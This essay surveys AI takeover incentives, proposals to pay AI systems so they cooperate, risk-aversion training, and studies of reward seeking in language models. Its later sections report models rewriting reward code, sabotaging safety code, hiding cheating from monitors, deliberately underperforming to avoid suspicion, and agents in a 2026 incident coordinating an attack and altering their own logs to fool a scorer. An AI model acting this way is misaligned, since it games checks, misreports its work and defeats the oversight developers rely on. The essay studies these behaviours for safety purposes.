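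People's responses can also make conflict more likely. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns a constant reward but may be shut down at any step. The agent can give up some reward once to remove that risk permanently, and with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, it would give up almost 49 steps' worth. Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the agent and shutting it down first. If the agent would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, people who know this have reason to shut it down first, so there is no stable peaceful outcome.

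In the model, every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, a takeover would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were high enough, and the chance required would depend on how safe the agent already was. The next table applies Saklakov's formulas to a takeover that can fail but has no cost.

| Chance of shutdown per step under human control | Expected reward without a takeover | Chance of success that makes a takeover worthwhile |
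|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | above 92% |
| 1% | 50 | above 51% |
| 10% | 9 | above 9% |

If people grow suspicious and raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step, an agent has less to lose by making an attempt. An agent that would have refused a 50% chance of success will now accept a 10% chance. People's caution may still be justified, because it leaves a dangerous agent less time to act.

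Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, objects that the chance of shutdown and the losses from conflict will both change over time. While a system depends on human industry, it would lose a lot by fighting, and cooperation is a faster route to independence, for example by building machine-run industry in space. As it becomes more independent, people lose the ability to shut it down, so it has less reason to attack them. The argument is qualitative, and Potapov doesn't claim that it removes the need for alignment. The argument also implies that mutual dependence may restrain an agent only for a while. During that time, people may be unable to promise that they will keep cooperating if they become more afraid, and the agent may be unable to show that it won't exploit an opportunity.

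### Paying an agent to leave the channel alone

Some birds stop chasing rivals when food is plentiful, and people might similarly give an agent so much of what it wants that a contest isn't worth the risk. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AI systems nearly anything they want that is cheap to provide, as long as nobody catches them undermining their developers' control and the payments don't make them much less useful or more ambitious.

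Reward is the essay's main example of something developers can easily provide. If a model's goal is for a grader to record a high score, developers can record one. If its goal is a training update based on that score, they can run the update on a copy that they never release. In the essay's hypothetical case, a model wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. Developers could give it 1 after every task, plus a small bonus for good work so that it keeps trying.

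Withholding reward has dangers too. Redwood Research discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which developers punish a model whenever they catch it cheating for reward. The model learns from the punishment to avoid detection, and eventually takes control to secure its reward. If developers had given it the reward from the start, it would have had less to gain from cheating or taking over.

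To find the right price, developers would make the model a series of real offers, looking for a cheap payment that it values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. A model that cares only about that thing should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than 99% of its confidence that developers will pay. That threshold is about 89% if the model is 90% confident, and just under 50% if it is 50% confident.

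*Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from a system that may want something far more expensive. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. The essay therefore proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, according to a formula with a ceiling:

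$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is the system's wealth in dollars. Economists call this pattern *constant absolute risk aversion*, because the system's choices between gambles don't change as it gets richer. A sure $40 is worth 0.330 to such a system, and an even chance of $100 is worth 0.316, so it takes the $40. It would take the gamble over a sure $37.

Suppose an attempt to seize control has a 10% chance of success, and failure leaves the agent with nothing. An agent that values reward linearly will accept only a payment worth more than a tenth of the prize, which is over 100 billion points for a prize of a trillion. If the agent counts an endless future of reward without discounting, no finite payment is enough.

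If the value of the prize is capped at 100 points, a payment of just over 10 points is enough, whether the prize is a thousand points or a trillion. With the formula above, the payment $x$ must satisfy $1 - e^{-0.01x} > 0.1$, so the smallest sufficient payment is about $10.54.

These figures apply only if the agent fully trusts the promise. If it thinks people will pay with probability $t$, it needs an offer of more than $0.1/t$ of the prize if its value is linear, or more than $-100\ln(1-0.1/t)$ dollars if its value is bounded.

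| Agent's confidence that people will pay | Payment needed, linear value | Payment needed, capped value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% of the prize | $10.54 |
| 50% | 20% of the prize | $22.31 |
| 20% | 50% of the prize | $69.31 |
| 11% | 91% of the prize | $240 |
| 10% | the whole prize | no amount is enough |

An agent with capped value can be paid cheaply not to attempt a takeover, as long as it thinks people are more likely to keep their promise to pay than a takeover is to succeed. In the Forethought example, a takeover has a 50% chance of success and the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay. It accepts $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future money at 10% a year.

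Payment can also buy smaller concessions. Suppose a task would reduce the agent's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an agent with linear value would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the risk-averse agent would want $1.99.

If a reward maximizer has a cap on reward per step and people already give it the maximum, it can gain only a more reliable supply from a takeover, so raising the reward beyond the cap would have no effect.

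The two proposals differ on what to pay with. Redwood Research would give a reward seeker its reward, which costs almost nothing. The Forethought essay recommends money or computing time instead, because a system that seems to want only points may also want something else, such as paperclips, and paying it in points might not weaken that desire. Money helps with almost any goal, so a system that is risk-averse about money should be cheap to pay whatever its goal is.

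Redwood Research recognizes that payment may not satisfy all of a model's motives. If 90% of its motivation takes little to satisfy and the other 10% is a desire for power, the desire for power may drive nearly everything the model does once it is paid. The model would still have a payment to lose if caught. But developers would need good evidence that its other motives were harmless, which is much harder to get than evidence that it likes reward.

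### Why an agent might not believe the offer

Developers control almost everything a model sees, including its evidence about whether they paid last time. They may also make false offers during tests, which gives a model reason to doubt the real ones. Promises about the distant future are especially weak, because the company or society that made them may have changed completely by then.

*Risk-Averse AIs* mainly replies that small promises are easier to believe. A company can build a public record of paying a few cents a day for years, which it can't do for a promise to hand over half the universe. It could also reserve a communication channel for true offers, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. A stronger measure would be to give the systems legal rights to own property and make contracts.

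This is a good reply if the agent can check the record. Redwood Research thinks a model may still suspect that developers planted its memories of past payments. It may also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust. Finding out what a model wants is difficult for the same reason. In the essay's two short trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of rewards and generally denied having preferences of its own. That may have been true, or the model may have expected developers to disapprove of such preferences.

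An agent that is cheap for its developers to pay might also be cheap for a criminal or another AI system to bribe. According to the Forethought essay, capped value helps the more trustworthy bidder. If the agent thinks its developers' $394 has a 51% chance of arriving and an outsider's offer has at most a 50% chance, the outsider can't win, however much they promise. But an outsider whom the agent trusted more than its developers would have the same advantage.

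### Whether training can produce such an agent

Developers can train models on small gambles, but they can't safely train them on real opportunities to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carries over to very high stakes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) showed that fine-tuning can move language models towards several attitudes to risk, though with varying accuracy.

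Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a less direct method. They described a risk-averse character in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gave these statements to one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, which never saw the statements, to respond as the first would. The training used open-ended decisions and left out the kind of numerical gamble used in the final test.

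In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. The first option is an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second is a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second is worth about 48 times as much on average, but the target character cares almost entirely about the chance of ruin, so it should choose the first.

All four models could play the character when they had its description. After training, the two Gemma models could play it nearly as well without the description, while the two Qwen models retained much less of it. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by embedding the decision in a larger task, the ranking of the methods depended on the model family. The best character-trained versions of the Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for versions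 trained directly on gambles. With Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting gambles that the target character would accept.

Too much risk aversion can also make an agent less cooperative. The Forethought essay compares cooperating for a 51% chance of a $394 payment with attempting to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. An agent with the intended level of risk aversion cooperates, but one that is ten times as risk-averse steals the $10. For an agent with a reward channel, the equivalent of the theft might be a small, low-risk act of tampering.

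Dhoot and colleagues' training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to choose sooner rewards over later ones. A shorter horizon generally makes an agent less willing to sacrifice reward for defence. It would also make delayed payments less attractive. Forethought wants to use such payments for work that people can't judge until years later, such as alignment research.

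These experiments used hypothetical gambles, and a model with long-term goals might pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real opportunity to take control. *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that risk aversion is a simple pattern, that developers can reward it accurately, and that it needn't be exact. Even if the formula's 0.01 were replaced by 0.000001, the $394 payment would rise only to about $3.9 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system. Developers therefore have a wide margin for error in the degree of risk aversion, but that margin doesn't help if a model stops acting risk-averse when the stakes become real.

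Even if paying a model works at first, it might not keep working. Redwood Research thinks payment could make a model lazy, and that developers might then train it to work harder while being paid. That training could teach the model to care less about the guaranteed part of its pay and more about doing better, so the old payment would no longer satisfy it.

### Whether a paid agent would still want more certainty

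Bostrom's argument about ten paperclips also applies to payment, since an agent that has nearly everything it wants may still try to make sure of keeping it. Under the Forethought formula, an agent certain of receiving $800 is within 0.04% of its ceiling. If it is only 99% sure that people will pay, it will attempt any takeover that has more than a 98.97% chance of success. Raising the offer to $8 million raises that threshold only to 99%. Once the offer exceeds a few hundred dollars, people can make a takeover much less attractive only by paying more reliably or by making the takeover more likely to fail.

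The same is true of quieter ways to protect the channel, such as hiding a backup of the grader, if discovery would end the agent's payments. As with any defence that risks provoking a loss, raising the value at stake doesn't change whether hiding a backup is worthwhile, but more reliable payment makes the backup less useful because there are fewer losses for it to prevent.

An agent this averse to risk might also want control to prevent a disaster. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that such an agent would value limiting a disaster almost as much as preventing it, and that it could use its wages to pay for limiting one. This argument is weaker for a reward maximizer. If its payments arrive through the reward channel, the disaster it fears would stop them, and money saved elsewhere would help only if it could buy the agent another source of reward.

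According to both proposals, payment won't restrain a system that is almost certain it could take over. The proposals are meant for earlier systems, which people might pay to admit what they want or to help make later systems safe. Critics can reply that payment may only persuade an agent to wait until it is stronger, whereas an early failed attempt would have warned everyone. But people would get that warning only by leaving the agent a real chance of success. An agent that overestimates its chances might attack despite the payment, and Redwood Research thinks overconfidence may be common in current systems, which often take on ambitious tasks that they can't reliably finish.

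## What present AI systems show about seeking and protecting reward

Offering a model reward as an incentive works only if the model wants reward, and it is not obvious that present systems do. A model may exploit a flawed score, as Wu and Tang's models did when they replaced the tests with print statements. It may choose its actions to raise its score, and so behave differently if it believed the grader rewarded something else. Or it may give something up now to secure later reward.

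Each behaviour needs its own evidence. To show that a model exploits a score, experimenters only need to compare what it did with what the designers wanted. To show that it acts with the score in mind, they have to change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. To measure securing, they would have to offer the model protection for future reward, vary how much it must give up in return, and find the point at which it stops accepting.

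*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that exploiting a score and seeking reward can occur separately. For example, a model may mark difficult tests as skipped out of habit, without reasoning about how it is scored, while a model that strongly seeks a high score may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

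### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system during training without becoming the system's goal. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward with its task unfinished over finishing the task and getting no reward. If training rewarded an agent for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway. Turner doesn't expect current training methods to produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake.

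Reward sets how strongly the training program reinforces what the network did in each attempt, but the network doesn't need a concept of reward.

Suppose a model can either do its task, for an average reward of 0.5, or tamper with the grader for a reward of 1. Let $p$ be its chance of tampering. In the simplest version of this training, where one adjustable number sets $p$, the average push towards tampering is proportional to

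$$p(1-p)(1-0.5).$$

At $p = 1/2$, the push toward tampering is 0.125. If the model tampers only one time in a million, the push is 250,000 times weaker, and if it never tampers, there is no push. The idealized agent AIXI would work out that tampering earns more and switch without having tried it. Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward. His objection covers only methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning from a model of the world, but developers use such methods to train language models.

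But a language model has read about cheating before this training starts, so its initial chance of tampering needn't be tiny. Wu and Tang's models tried to edit their tests almost at once. Training on many different tasks may also favour a general strategy over a collection of separate tricks. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function, so a model might learn to do it everywhere.

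Cohen's argument for expecting a takeover concerns agents that plan rationally for reward. Its answer to Turner is that not every system has to fit this description, since Cohen expects at least one of the most advanced agents to satisfy all six assumptions. That answer is reasonable if one such agent is enough for a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think that any particular system in use today seeks reward.

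### What exploiting a score leads to

In an experiment Anthropic described in 2024, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious loopholes. The model then rewrote the code for its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials.

Exploitation is much more common when it is easy. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting had two small models grade their own work. When these grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate. A high grade takes no more effort to write than a low one, so the experiment did not test what the models would have given up to get a higher one.

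MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how learning to cheat on training tasks affects a model's other behavior. They taught a model ways to exploit graders, through either invented documents or prompts, and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to those tasks. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

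The evidence counts against reading the model's sabotage of the cheating detector as a defence of reward, although an agent protecting its reward channel might well do the same. None of the model's future reward depended on the detector, and the sabotage had no measured downside for the model. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Cheating earned the same reward either way, so the wider misbehaviour seems to have depended on how the model interpreted its cheating, perhaps as a sign of what kind of system it was.

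*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that training on text that discusses a model's tendency to cheat, without examples of cheating, can raise or lower how often the model cheats. A model may therefore partly be acting out what it has read about AI systems. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar settings but didn't become broadly misaligned. Outside its training tasks, it did little more than seek success or reward when it could do so "fairly easily". That remark suggests the model would give up little to get reward, though it isn't a measurement of how much.

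### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence that models take scoring into account when they act comes from Højmark and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI's o3. They took four versions of the model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training, and made 36 copies of each. They then trained each copy on invented documents about what different authorities prefer. For example, one copy's documents might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who want double ones, while another's would describe the reverse. Since neither style is better, a model indifferent to its grader would have little reason to follow the grader's preference.

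The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task.

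| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the case with the 9% figure, the documents also told the model that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, but the late version usually left it unfinished. This comes close to Turner's test of choosing reward without completing the task, although the model may also have valued honesty for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made both versions more honest regardless of what the grader wanted. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

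They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On one coding-style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit a score can make a model more responsive to graders in general, but the size of the effect can vary greatly between models.

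These results suggest that training leaves behind more than fixed habits. A fixed habit of using single quotation marks would not reverse just because a document said the grader preferred double ones. However, the experiments covered only one training run of one OpenAI model, mostly on short programming tasks, and did not test the version OpenAI released. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

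Asking a model directly, or telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards, is less reliable. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. A model can also take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

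A model might also follow its grader only to avoid retraining. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses a common reaction to o3's reasoning, that the model sought reward only in its current episode and was therefore less worrying. A more cautious answer in that discussion is that "we can't tell what it is".

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions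 and reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out the answers the test expected, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. So they put most of their joint effort into understanding or fooling the scorer. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

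The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI had never set up. As METR understands it, they could have submitted the answers they already had. Instead they spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they wrongly believed existed, which is good evidence that they were acting with the score in mind. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Wherever METR found them explaining why, they wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people.

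METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning and on AI assistants to analyse that reasoning, though it describes the assistants as often unreliable. Its records also cover only agents that found the message board, a small fraction of those that OpenAI launched. The records can't show how an ordinary agent would behave, or how the same models act when nobody seems to be grading them. Højmark and colleagues treat reward seeking as something that can vary between settings within the same model.

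Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but might teach the others how to cheat, and several runs crashed or ended as a result. If a pass is worth 1 point and an agent would otherwise have passed with probability $p$, it gives up $p$ points on average when an experiment ends its run.

For many volunteers, $p$ was close to zero. An agent that had already seen the expected answer believed that the scorer would disqualify it, and coordinators often recruited agents with little of their computing budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss". The others warned an agent that hadn't yet seen its answer not to use an untested trick, because its chance of a valid score was more valuable. The agents distributed risk much as an economist would recommend, but those that took the most risk generally thought they had the least to lose.

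For the same reason, the agents gave up nothing by spending time on the scorer. Their task was impossible, so they had no better way to earn a score. A sunbird that could find no other flowers would likewise lose little by staying to fight over a poor patch.

The volunteers were also not protecting their own future reward. An agent that counts only the reward for its current episode gains nothing from a discovery made after its run ends, though one that also counts other copies' reward might. METR gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers and thought the research would be widely useful. They may also have been imitating other agents. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined the attack, even though agents realized that it was unethical and outside their task.

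### What a system would give up

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an agent that gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and assigns a cost to honest work, to cheating and to concealing the cheating. A monitor catches concealed cheating less often than open cheating. An agent that is caught loses the reward only after developers introduce a penalty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that honest work reduces an agent's payoff by 0.4, cheating reduces it by 0.1, and concealing the cheating reduces it by another 0.1. The monitor detects 80% of open cheating but 30% of concealed cheating.

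| Choice | Average gain before the penalty | Average gain after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The penalty makes the agent honest when the task is solvable, but the agent now hides its cheating when the task is impossible. Concealment secures reward, and the agent will use it as long as it costs less than 0.5, the amount by which it lowers the chance of being caught. The model thus has the kind of threshold Brown proposed for birds.

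Developers could also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. According to *Fixed or just hidden?*, OpenAI has announced that it will do essentially this. With these figures, the reward has to be above 0.5 to be worth more than concealed cheating. If nobody can check the reports, it also has to stay below 0.6, or the agent will gain by reporting solvable tasks as impossible. Better monitoring would widen this range by making concealed cheating less rewarding.

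In an episode that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos appears to have sacrificed some accuracy to lower its risk of being caught. As Højmark and colleagues recount it, the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But this is a single episode, and nobody varied the size of the sacrifice to see when the model would refuse to make it. The model may also have been protecting its score on that one task rather than later reward.

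Metoyer's experiment with simple agents did vary a price, but it was the price of tampering and not of keeping the ability to tamper.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses questions in which a language model chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. The model only states a preference about imaginary rewards, and the experimenters instruct it to answer as someone patient or as someone impatient. Its answers therefore don't measure how long the model itself would wait for a reward, or its discount factor, which would be valuable to know.

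None of these studies measures how much a system will give up to protect future reward. The evidence is overwhelming that some models exploit scores, and now fairly strong that some act with the score in mind. There are only suggestive cases of models securing future reward, and in those cases what the model gave up was close to zero, unknown or the same throughout.

If a study did find that a model would give something up to protect its reward, researchers would still have to establish why. Redwood Research argues that several motives close to reward seeking are at least as plausible as reward seeking itself. A model motivated only by finishing its tasks might also protect a grader if its work would not count when the grader was broken. Researchers could distinguish these motives by offering the model a way to protect its reward when the task would succeed regardless. A model motivated only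 by the task should then give up nothing for that protection.
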